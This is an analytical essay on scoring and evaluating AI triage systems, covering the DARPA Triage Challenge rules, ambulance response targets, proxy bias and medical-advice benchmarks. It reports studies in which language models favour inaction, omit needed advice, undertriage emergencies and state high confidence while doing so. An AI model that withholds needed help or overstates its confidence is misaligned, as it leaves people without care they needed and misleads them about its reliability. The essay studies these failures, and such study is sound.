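The philosopher Julian Savulescu proposes a method called collective reflective equilibrium, which combines public opinion and ethical theory. Researchers first find out what the public prefers through surveys, citizens' juries or online games. One such game, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million choices about how driverless cars should behave. The researchers then apply several ethical theories to the same cases. Where the theories conflict with the public's preferences, the researchers revise one or the other until they are all consistent.

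Public opinion and ethical theory sometimes agree from the start. In one survey that Savulescu describes, 107 of 109 people would save five sailors rather than one, and two would toss a coin. Utilitarianism supports the majority's choice, as does the argument that people who didn't know which group they would be in would choose to save the larger one. Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson therefore made saving the most people the compulsory first step of a procedure for allocating ventilators. This step is based on how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. Each society can choose among optional later steps, such as a lottery or some priority by age.

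But the surveys also found that people preferred to save non-disabled patients over disabled ones. A system that learned directly from these answers would give C lower priority for being blind. Savulescu supports equal consideration of blind people, so theory should presumably override the public's preference here. The method doesn't yet specify when theory should do so, and Savulescu admits that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide which of the two to revise.

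John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" and thinks that moral theory alone should settle such questions. Savulescu replies that philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and that a policy in a democracy also needs public support. This is a fair defence of consulting the public, but it doesn't justify training a system on survey answers without comparing them with moral theory, which is the step that could catch a prejudice.

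### Whose choices to copy, and when

Doctors differ in how they approach triage as well as in their conclusions. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports that some physicians relied on official checklists or frailty scores, some mentioned maximising utility, and others stressed personal experience that a checklist couldn't capture. An algorithm matched to one of these physicians would not fit many of the others.

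Choices also change with the setting. In a simulated mass-casualty incident described in *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident*, many paramedics were visibly nervous and decided spontaneously instead of following the triage rules they had learned. In the group without technical help, only 58% of decisions matched those of three experienced emergency physicians. A designer who learns from choices made under pressure may build a system that copies panic as if it were a set of values, but medics may not act in an emergency on the answers they gave calmly at a desk. McVay and colleagues offer some reassurance, since answers to their assessment predicted the order in which medics treated and evacuated casualties in virtual reality, though a simulation is much calmer than a real attack.

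*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate to a system depends on how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it can take, as well as on whether it shares the user's values. Suppose a medic wants to save the most people and can choose between two systems. The first shares that aim but puts A's chance of survival with immediate treatment at 0.70, when it is 0.30. It picks A then B, which actually gives 1.60 expected survivors. The second has accurate estimates but requires a 10% chance for everyone, so it picks B then A, which gives 1.70. The second system is better by the medic's own standard, although a test of matching priorities would favour the first.

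Human priorities may also look more impartial than they are when a program copies them. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, people regarded autonomous computer programs as unbiased more often than they did human staff. A program steered to favour the medic's own unit would still be biased.

### Omission bias in people and language models

People often prefer a harm from doing nothing to an equal or smaller harm from acting. Psychologists call this omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, found that people hesitated to give a child a vaccine that could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child.

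Hospitals show a similar pattern. Savulescu observes that doctors are more comfortable with "first come, first served" because it looks as if nobody has made a decision. In his surveys, members of the public were willing to move a ventilator from a patient with a poor prognosis to one with a better prognosis, which he says doctors rarely if ever do. An algorithm trained on hospital records would therefore learn to move ventilators less often than the public wants.

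Some of that reluctance may reflect the moral objections to taking treatment away. But a medic who stays with A when B would gain more might value loyalty to a current patient or might just find it hard to walk away, and the choice looks the same either way. The "continuing care" label would cover both motives, so the algorithm would copy the hesitation as well as the loyalty. Researchers could separate the two by varying which patient the medic treats first. If the medic stays with A after starting on A, but chooses B when both are still waiting, the starting point is making the difference, and the researchers can then ask the medic whether it should.

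Language models can add biases of their own. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with representative American participants. In dilemmas where weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The same patterns appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases mainly to that training.

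The bias towards "no" is harder to defend than a preference for inaction, because no moral theory makes the right choice depend on wording. If a medic who has started on A asks a model with this bias, "Should I leave A and treat B?", the answer "no" means staying with A. If the medic instead asks, "Should I stay with A?", the answer "no" means leaving. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a designer can easily check by asking each question both ways, and can reject any system whose advice changes.

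Triage tests have mostly checked whether researchers can steer a model, so they could miss this fault. For example, *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) instructs models to decide based on how much a patient would benefit from being seen a day earlier, and to let similar decisions by other experts influence them. If those experts were slow to act, the second instruction would make the model follow the first less closely.

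### Contexts, averages and limits

Defenders of steerable systems reply that there should be no single set of priorities, because circumstances differ. Turek argues that fixed risk values won't work in combat, where the commander's intent changes with the situation. Savulescu compares ethical policies to speed limits, which can reasonably differ between countries with different roads and values, although 100 kilometres an hour past a school crossing is wrong anywhere.

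This reply explains why priorities might change between a battlefield and a hospital, but it is less convincing when two medics would treat the same casualties differently. Casualty A has no chance of survival if the system copies one medic and a 0.30 chance if it copies the other, and has no say in which medic is on duty. Human triage already has this problem, but a service that uses software could give all its medics the same priorities, so it needs a reason for keeping the differences.

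A service could instead average over the views that people find plausible, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose it gives 0.7 to maximising expected survivors and 0.3 to raising the lowest chance. B then C scores 0.7 × 1.80, or 1.26. A then B scores 0.7 × 1.60 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 1.21, so B then C ranks first. But the two views use different units, and someone has to choose an exchange rate between them. If a point of the lowest chance counts three times as much, perhaps because there are three casualties, A then B rises to 1.39 and ranks first. Averaging makes moral uncertainty explicit, but the exchange rate can matter as much as the weights.

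Some human preferences should have no influence on an autonomous system. A medic with a high affiliation focus might put a comrade ahead of a wounded enemy out of loyalty, which the Geneva Convention forbids. Researchers have good reason to measure this attribute, since they need to know whether it affects medics' decisions, but a working system should not copy it.

Removing unlawful plans from the list isn't enough to enforce such a limit, because the same plan can be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. If C is an enemy soldier, choosing B then A because of C's nationality is unlawful, but choosing it to give everyone at least a 10% chance could be lawful. The designer therefore has to keep nationality, and anything that reveals it, out of the information used to rank casualties. A simple check is to change only C's uniform in the input and see whether the plan changes.

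## Choosing scores and proxy measures

Survival is a slow, noisy measure of whether a system meets its objective. In the three-casualty case, helping B and then C saves an average of 0.20 more people per incident than helping A and then B. But luck also affects who lives, so a service would need to follow about 165 incidents under each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Most teams therefore score a proxy they can measure the same day, such as how many casualties a robot finds, though raising that score may not save more people.

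The DARPA Triage Challenge is a useful case because DARPA published its scoring rules and changed them between the annual events in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Teams sent robots among volunteers and manikins with simulated wounds. The robots' reports went to a DARPA computer, which compared them with the casualties' true condition.

### When a guess costs nothing

Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) report in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* that each casualty was worth up to 12 points under the 2024 rules. Correctly reporting whether a casualty had severe bleeding earned four points in the first half of the run and two points later, as did correctly reporting whether they had difficulty breathing. Reports on wounds in four body regions were worth up to two points in total, as were reports on three signs of alertness. A wrong answer scored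 zero, the same as a blank, so a robot that guessed at random about severe bleeding in the first half, without examining the casualty, would earn two points on average.

Rusiecki's team, Chiron from Carnegie Mellon University, used sensors that left most answers blank. The researchers added a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities used to infer missing findings from the available ones. Three experts in emergency medicine described the links in words, and the engineers turned the words into numbers. For example, they gave a person with a head wound a 0.7 chance of having closed eyes. A later paper, *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026), breaks down the results for 20 casualties with nine findings each.

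| | Sensors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings attempted, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |
| Accuracy among attempts | 46% | 56% |
| Points, out of 240 | 41 | 106 |

The team reported nearly four times as many correct findings and two and a half times as many wrong ones, but the wrong ones didn't affect its score. The sensors had produced no answers about head wounds, torso wounds or movement, so the network inferred all 57 of its answers on these from other findings, and 34 were right. That could help a medic who knows which findings are inferred. But if the map shows them the same way as direct observations, a wrong "no severe bleeding" could send the medic past someone who is dying.

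DARPA began to penalise errors the following year. Under its *Systems Competition Rules* (2025), a correct answer about severe bleeding or breathing difficulty earned four points and a wrong one lost two. Answers gained or lost one point for each body region and two for each sign of alertness, and blanks scored zero. Answering about severe bleeding raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right, p, was above one third, because 4p is then greater than 2(1 − p). Guessing by coin toss therefore still gained one point on average.

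Applying these values to Chiron's answers from 2024 gives 18 points for the sensors alone and 84 for the sensors with the network. These totals leave out location, vital signs, speed bonuses and a rule that no casualty could score below zero. The network's answers were wrong more than half the time on arm wounds and on all three signs of alertness. Leaving those answers blank would have raised the total from 84 to 109. The penalties therefore gave teams a reason to report only their stronger inferences.

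However, a false "absent" and a false "present" carried the same penalty. Suppose three casualties in ten are bleeding severely. A robot that reports "absent" for everyone without looking averages 2.2 points out of a possible four (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2), yet it misses every casualty who is bleeding severely. Deducting ten points for a false "absent" would lower that average to −0.2.

In 2025, teams lost no points for wrong heart or breathing rates, and a report had to contain at least three health findings to score at all. A team that knew only where a casualty lay therefore had a reason to fill in plausible numbers. Any heart rate within five beats per minute of the true rate counted as correct, so a network that tended to predict a normal rate for everyone, like the Pennsylvania team's early one, could gain points without risking any.

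Another way to discourage guessing is to have the robot report a probability, then deduct the square of its error. If the robot reports p when the chance of severe bleeding is q, the expected deduction is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average loss is smallest when p equals q, so the robot scores best by reporting the chance its evidence supports. With no evidence either way, reporting 0.5 loses 0.25, while a confident "present" or "absent" loses 0.5 on average. Chiron's network already calculates such probabilities. But a busy medic needs a decision, so someone would still have to choose the probability at which a map pin turns red.

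### The rules for the final

In the 2026 final, teams first took four separate tests: finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed assessment and vital signs. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) gives this formula for the first:

score = 100 × Σᵢ (Lᵢ − 0.5 × Kᵢ) / (C × T)

The 15-minute run contains T = 180 steps of five seconds each. C is the number of casualties, Lᵢ the number found by step i, and Kᵢ the number of false alarms by then. A negative total counts as zero. A casualty found immediately earns full credit, and one found after five minutes earns two thirds.

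A false alarm subtracts half of what a correct find at the same moment would add, so reporting raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above one third. By the earlier threshold formula, this is equivalent to counting a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm. The drone whose warm shapes each had a 0.10 chance of being a person would therefore score best by reporting none of them, unless it could take a closer look.

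The formula also determines how much delay lowers the score. Suppose a robot is 60% sure that it has found someone, with ten minutes left. Reporting now adds an average of 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4 of a casualty, to the score for each of the ten minutes. Taking w minutes to make certain first adds an average of 0.6 of a casualty for each of the remaining 10 − w minutes. On average, the robot scores more by checking first if this takes less than 3 minutes 20 seconds. DARPA defines severe bleeding as bleeding that needs treatment within five minutes, but in this test a minute's delay lowers the score by the same amount for a severed artery as for a broken wrist.

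For alertness, evacuation priority and vital signs, the score is the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct, wrong and missing ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a blank, so teams again lose nothing by guessing, as in 2024. DARPA limits how many casualties a team can report, partly to discourage guessing, but a team can still guess the condition of a casualty it has found.

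### Eighty points without a rescue

The four best teams moved on to runs in which robots and medics worked together. The robots were alone at the scene for ten minutes. After that, the medics could enter and casualties began to deteriorate. DARPA combined five measures into a score out of 100 and added a bonus for autonomy.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of severe casualties whom a medic reaches in time to treat | 20 |
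| Fast, accurate location of casualties by machines | 25 |
| Fast, accurate triage by machines | 25 |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15 |
| Seats on the first evacuation vehicles given to the most urgent casualties | 15 |
| Bonus for at least 60% autonomous operation | 15 |

A team that treated no severe casualty in time would lose only the first 20 points and could still score up to 80 out of 100, or 95 out of 115 with the bonus. Reaching this maximum would require enough unresponsive but living casualties to fill the evacuation seats. If all of those casualties had died, the maximum would be 65, or 80 with the bonus. These figures also depend on a rule that excludes anyone who dies during the run from the location and triage scores. They are correct only if the rule removes these people from the total as well as the count, as its wording suggests.

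The weights imply trade-offs that few people would choose openly. If ten casualties will die without treatment, reaching one of them in time earns two points. Locating every casualty two minutes sooner also earns two points, because the location score covers 25 minutes. The autonomy bonus earns as many points as seven and a half rescues.

Because the bonus is all or nothing, it can also discourage a rescue. Suppose a team has used exactly ten minutes of manual control in a 25-minute run when a robot dog gets stuck on its way to a bleeding person. If the team took over for a few seconds, it would lose 15 points. Saving the person would earn two, plus a few more for location, triage and evacuation, so the team would score higher by leaving the robot stuck.

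DARPA had reasonable grounds for giving treatment a small weight. The number of people treated depends on the medics' speed as well as the machines, and with ten severe casualties, one wrong turn can change it by a tenth. Scores for location and triage measure the machines' performance more directly, and finding people sooner should usually lead to earlier treatment. But in a real incident, treating someone in time doesn't guarantee survival, so counting people treated in time has the same fault as counting treated red-tagged casualties, which favoured A then B.

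### The November 2026 final

About 500 volunteers played the casualties at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. Each wore an earpiece that told them when their condition was getting worse. TecnoAndroid reports that each semifinal run had 34 casualties, with day runs in a market hit by a tornado and night runs at a military base that had been attacked. RoboScout's equipment failed on the first day, so the team retrained its models overnight. It came second in the semifinals, then beat DART in the last round. DART had won the two earlier events using only drones, and had led RoboScout by 728 to 630 in 2025, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*. DART's drones were very fast but could assess each casualty only once.

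RoboScout and its medics found about twice as many casualties as the two unaided medics, but the published comparison doesn't show how many people were treated in time. Some of the gain may also come from the machines' ten-minute head start, which a real service would have only if its drones reached the scene before its medics. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the teams had "decisively proven" that humans and machines working together outperform the alternatives (quoted in Herschbach). Infobae writes that DARPA rewarded RoboScout for saving the most lives, although 80 of the 100 basic points measured other things.

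RoboScout's manual control took up nearly 40% of each run, just under the limit for the bonus, according to Infobae. The rules measure autonomy by proxy, counting time as manual whenever an operator is inside a marked zone around the controls. Steering one robot while the others work alone counts the same as steering all of them, so the figure doesn't show how much of the robots' work the operators did. It also doesn't show why they took over when they did.

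In one respect, the scoring seems to have matched good practice. Five minutes before the end of the last run, RoboScout's medics paused treatment to review priorities and caught three cases of hidden internal bleeding. The rules scored evacuation priorities against each casualty's condition in those final five minutes, so a late review could earn points as well as find patients the first assessment had missed. In a real incident, nobody knows in advance when the response will end, and the value of such a pause depends on who is still waiting for treatment.

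### England's eight-minute target

Ambulance services have used scores for much longer. From the 1990s, services in England had a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) recounts that some services managed only about 40% in 2000. After the government began publishing star ratings that depended partly on the target, even the worst service reported nearly 70% by 2003. *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services for Emergency Calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that England was the only UK country to meet the target and the only one where missing it damaged a service's public rating.

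Some of this improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also differed in when they started timing a response and in the share of emergency calls they put in category A, which ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

A service can meet a response-time target just by changing the category of some calls. Suppose it has 300 category A calls and reaches 210 of them in time, or 70%. If it moves 30 of the late calls to a lower category, it has reached 210 out of 270, or 78%, and meets the target, though no ambulance has arrived any sooner. If dispatchers then treat similar calls as less urgent, the next 30 people may wait longer.

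Services could also stop the clock by sending a motorcycle or car, which couldn't carry a patient. When NHS England replaced the target in 2017, it said that dispatchers sometimes sent several vehicles to one call, and that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment had a "hidden wait" for an ambulance after the clock had stopped.

The new standard for the most urgent calls was an average of seven minutes, with 90% of responses within 15. For patients in the next category who needed transport, the clock stopped only when the vehicle that carried them arrived. This rule closed one loophole, but averages and percentiles can still hide a long wait. If nine ambulances each arrive in five minutes and a tenth takes 25, the service meets both parts of the seven-minute standard, even if the slowest response is always to the same remote village.

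### Reaching people in time and keeping them alive

A response-time target can also put ambulances in the wrong place. Planners often choose bases to maximise coverage, the share of calls that an ambulance can reach within a set time. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2008), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, replaced that cut-off with a survival function. One function they used came from cardiac arrests in Ontario:

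chance of survival = 1 / (1 + exp(0.679 + 0.262t))

The chance of survival is 18.8% with a response time of three minutes, 5.9% at eight minutes and 3.6% at ten. In a study using data from Edmonton, planning with survival functions gave better ambulance locations than planning for coverage.

Suppose a service can put its only ambulance in one of two places. From a base between two towns, it reaches everyone in eight minutes. From a base in the larger town, it reaches 60% of patients in three minutes and the other 40% in ten.

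| Base | Reached within eight minutes | Survivors per 100 cardiac arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Between the towns | 100% | 5.9 |
| In the larger town | 60% | 12.7 |

Maximising coverage selects the base that saves fewer than half as many people. Under the cut-off, arriving in three minutes counts the same as arriving in eight, and arriving in ten counts as a complete failure.

A cut-off doesn't always do this much damage. McLay and Mayorga tested several in *Evaluating Emergency Medical Service Performance Measures* (2010), using data from Hanover County, Virginia. Placing ambulances to maximise coverage within seven or eight minutes also maximised survival. Limits of nine or ten minutes gave rural patients a better chance of survival. A service with good local data could therefore keep a simple target if it first checked which cut-off agreed with its objective.

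The survival objective also has drawbacks. In the two-town example, it lowers the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest in the smaller town from 5.9% to 3.6%. Cardiac arrests are a small share of emergency calls, so a plan based on them alone may work poorly for people with strokes or serious bleeding.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The developers used predicted medical cost as a proxy for need. Cost seems a sensible proxy because sick people usually cost more to treat, and the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

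But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. So they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

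Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem. The researchers instead trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for a similar model trained on cost. The researchers also worked with the developer to try a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

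The replacement, a count of illnesses, is also a proxy. It can miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor, and it measures need rather than how much treatment would help. A rescue service could make a similar mistake if its software placed ambulances according to past emergency calls. People who have learned that help comes late may call less often, and the software would then place even fewer ambulances near them.

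### Repairing a score

When a score measures the wrong thing, as predicted cost did, the obvious remedy is to measure something closer to the real objective. Following patients until they recover or die would be best, but this takes time and many incidents. In a simulation, the organisers can give each casualty a survival function and award points equal to the chance of survival when treatment begins. Treating B then C would score 1.80 every time, whereas real outcomes vary with luck. The score would be only as accurate as the survival functions, and builders could learn to exploit errors in them.

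A score that drops sharply at a cut-off should be made gradual. DARPA could award 0.25 points for each percentage point of autonomous operation up to 60%. In a 25-minute run, another minute of manual control would then lose the team one point instead of 15, so freeing the stuck robot to reach the bleeding person would be worthwhile. However, a team with 30% autonomy would earn half the bonus, and DARPA may want to reward only systems that mostly run themselves. Gradual scores are also harder to explain. The English target was probably influential partly because anyone could easily see which services had failed.

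Organisers can stop difficult cases from dropping out of the count by fixing the list of cases at the start. Suppose ten of 34 casualties die before any robot finds them, and the robots locate and classify the other 24 immediately. The team gets all 50 points for location and triage if the dead are removed from the total, but only 35 if they are kept in. DARPA had a reason to exclude casualties who died, because its computer gave teams the positions of the dead on request, but it could have kept them in the total and accepted only reports made before their deaths. Fixing the list is easy in a simulation, where the organisers placed every casualty, but much harder after a real disaster. An ambulance service would need independent reviewers to recheck the categories of a sample of calls without seeing the response times.

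Effort shifting from unscored work to scored work is the hardest problem, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule or falsifying a record. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Weaker rewards may then produce better work overall, but they also give people less reason to improve the measured work.

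Adding measures helps if they cover the neglected work. Once response times were measured until a suitable vehicle arrived, England's ambulance services had less reason to send a motorcycle to a patient who needed transport. But each new measure needs a weight, and people may direct effort at the measure itself. Competition organisers could also announce a range for every weight and draw the exact values after the runs, so that a team couldn't safely neglect treatment to gain points for locating casualties. This would make planning harder for teams, and the loser of a $1.5 million prize could fairly complain that a different draw would have changed the result.

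## Testing for harms of omission

A score with sensible weights can still miss a harm of omission if evaluators look only at a system's output. Suppose a system sends the medic to B and then A. An evaluator who reads the instructions will find nothing wrong, because both people need treatment and the treatment is safe. C's chance of survival is 0.20 lower than under the best plan, but C doesn't appear in the output. To notice the loss, the evaluator has to start from a separate list of everyone who needed help.

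Medical advice has the same problem. For a simple urinary infection, good advice includes a urine test, an antibiotic and a warning about when to come back. A chatbot that leaves out the warning has written nothing false, so a doctor checking its answer for mistakes could easily approve it.

### The NOHARM benchmark

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test around such lists. They drew 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, and changed enough details to stop anyone identifying the patients. Eight language models suggested good and bad responses to each case, and the researchers merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test.

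Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. The further the rating is from 5, the more severe the error, so omitting an action rated 9 is as serious as recommending one rated 1. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agree that it is.

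In the first version of the study, omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors of 31 language models. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommends no intervention. It made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, compared with 11.8 to 14.6 for the best models. All 29 were omissions, so the adviser would have received a perfect score if only harmful recommendations had been counted.

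That version gave each model three scores. Safety measured how well a model avoided harmful errors of both kinds, completeness measured how many of the appropriate actions it recommended, and restraint measured how well it avoided actions of doubtful value. Safety was highest at middling levels of restraint. A hypothetical case with six necessary actions shows why. A very restrained model might make three suggestions, all of them necessary, and so make three errors by omitting the other three. A less restrained model might make eight suggestions, of which five are necessary and one is harmful, so it makes two errors, one omission and one harmful suggestion. A model with no restraint might make 20 suggestions, which include all six necessary actions but also five harmful ones, so it makes five errors.

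### What changed in the current version

Wu and colleagues revised the study substantially in 2026.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 100 cases | The same number of cases, plus 1,000 variants |
| Systems in the main analysis | 31 language models | 20 language models and 4 clinical search tools |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | Over 80% |
| Doing nothing | 29 severe errors | Potential for severe harm in 37% of cases |
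| AI systems | 11.8 to 14.6 severe errors for the best models | Potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
| Main scores | Safety, completeness, restraint | F1 |

Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous between the two versions, so the rise from 29 to 37 must come from a change in how the researchers rate or count errors. This means the other figures aren't directly comparable either. But in both versions every leading model did better than inaction, and most severe errors were omissions. The clinical search tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest error rates.

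The 37% figure also means that doing nothing had no potential for severe harm in the other 63% of cases. A team that tests a rescue system mostly on casualties who would recover without help will learn little about the harm its omissions can cause.

F1, the new main score, combines precision (the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the model recommends):

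F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, and omitting them would be one severe error, one moderate error and two mild ones, for a total weight of 34. A model that recommends only the action with a weight of 8 has perfect precision, but its recall is 8/34, or 0.24, and its F1 is 0.38. If it recommends only the action with a weight of 24, its F1 is 0.83. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

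Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave consistent rankings of the models. The weights don't show that a severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, so a rescue service shouldn't copy them into its objective.

The 1,000 variants change details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on them. For a rescue system, the equivalent test would change the casualty's clothing or the weather and check whether the system still reports the same wound.

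The omission figures probably overstate how often the models missed something important. The grading software often counted an action as omitted when the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of its task. General-purpose models also improved when the prompt asked for complete advice, although the clinical search tools got worse. However, eight language models proposed the actions on the list, so an action that all eight missed may also be missing from the test.

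A more basic limit is that the ratings describe potential harm. Nobody followed patients who received the models' advice, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of real injury. Most of the cases were also puzzling but not urgent, so they provide little evidence of how a system would handle severe bleeding.

### Advice that the doctor leaves out

Omissions can also happen after a system has given good advice. In the current version, 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases. They handled two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked, in random order. Doctors scored higher with access to AI but still below the leading models working alone, and many barely used it.

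In the chat records, doctors often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and GPT-5.4's. So a rescue service should test both what the map shows and what medics do after reading it. If a drone finds C but the medic overlooks the pin, C still goes untreated.

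Having a second model review the first one's answer can correct some omissions. Wu and colleagues found that this worked best when a strong model did the final review, and that teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions on a separate scale from 0 to 4 and applies it to six models across 60 scenarios. In one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky activity, GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4, while the other five models scored 1 or 2. Seven of GPT-5.2's entries are blank because there was no response. For a rescue system, a blank may be the worst omission, so testers should count blanks as omissions unless their own equipment caused them.

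### Undertriage by health chatbots

A chatbot that tells people how soon to see a doctor can harm them by telling them to wait. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that OpenAI had launched in January. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with measurements such as laboratory results and one without. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. In each of 960 responses, the tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

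In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses covered only two conditions. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The ketoacidosis errors occurred only when the message included laboratory results, and some of the explanations called normal potassium and kidney results reassuring. In another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the tool undertriaged no one.

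The study also tested whether ChatGPT Health displays a banner with a crisis line when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of 14 case descriptions. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when laboratory results were left out and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. A tester who saw only the first set would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

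OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about real performance. The company told Pulse that it welcomed independent research and kept updating the model. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI responded to an earlier study by saying that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT.

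The objection about the design has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 case descriptions to six other models. They compared the original prompt, which required a single-letter recommendation and didn't let the model ask questions first, with three other formats. The table gives the results for the four emergency descriptions behind the 51.6% figure.

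| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

All the undertriage in the 50% row was advice to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Whether this advice leads to harm depends on what the patient does next, which a single-message test can't show. A doctor who reviewed a small sample of the answers thought most were safe and doubted that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. The 51.6% therefore depends partly on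 the baseline the original researchers chose for asthma.

This weakens the headline figure but doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health. Each format also produced new answers, so they can't tell whether a format led to worse advice or stricter scoring. They recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so a model can ask questions before it gives its final advice.

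More recent models also undertriage when they answer in ordinary prose. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Doctors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) reports similar rates across all its questions, from 10.0% for ChatGPT to 22.2% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

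Asking a chatbot how confident it is won't reliably catch these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 cases of emergency undertriage came with high stated confidence, as did 95.6% of all answers with a confidence rating.

Overall accuracy can be misleading too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six models, but half of its 50 cases required immediate emergency care. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would be right half the time and would never undertriage. Testers should report results for both that program and one that does nothing. A system worth using should cause far fewer omissions than doing nothing and far fewer unnecessary visits than sending everyone.

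### Evidence from real patients

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls performance in real triage the "litmus test" for patient-facing diagnostic AI. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, reports undertriage rates from 2% (9 of 581) to 17.2% (151 of 877). The lower rate may reflect a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful cases. A third study found undertriage in 14 of 126 assessments, none of which involved life-threatening symptoms.

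No study in the review reported a serious adverse event attributed to the tools. This is only mildly reassuring. If a tool's omissions killed one user in 1,000, a study of 581 people would have a 56% chance of including no such death. Researchers may also fail to connect a death at home with the tool's advice to stay there.

*Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes a test on adults who had walked into an emergency department in stable condition. The app undertriaged 145 of them, but the researchers didn't assess what happened to the patients afterwards. Everyone tested had already reached hospital, so the study couldn't measure harm to people an app like this might persuade to stay at home.

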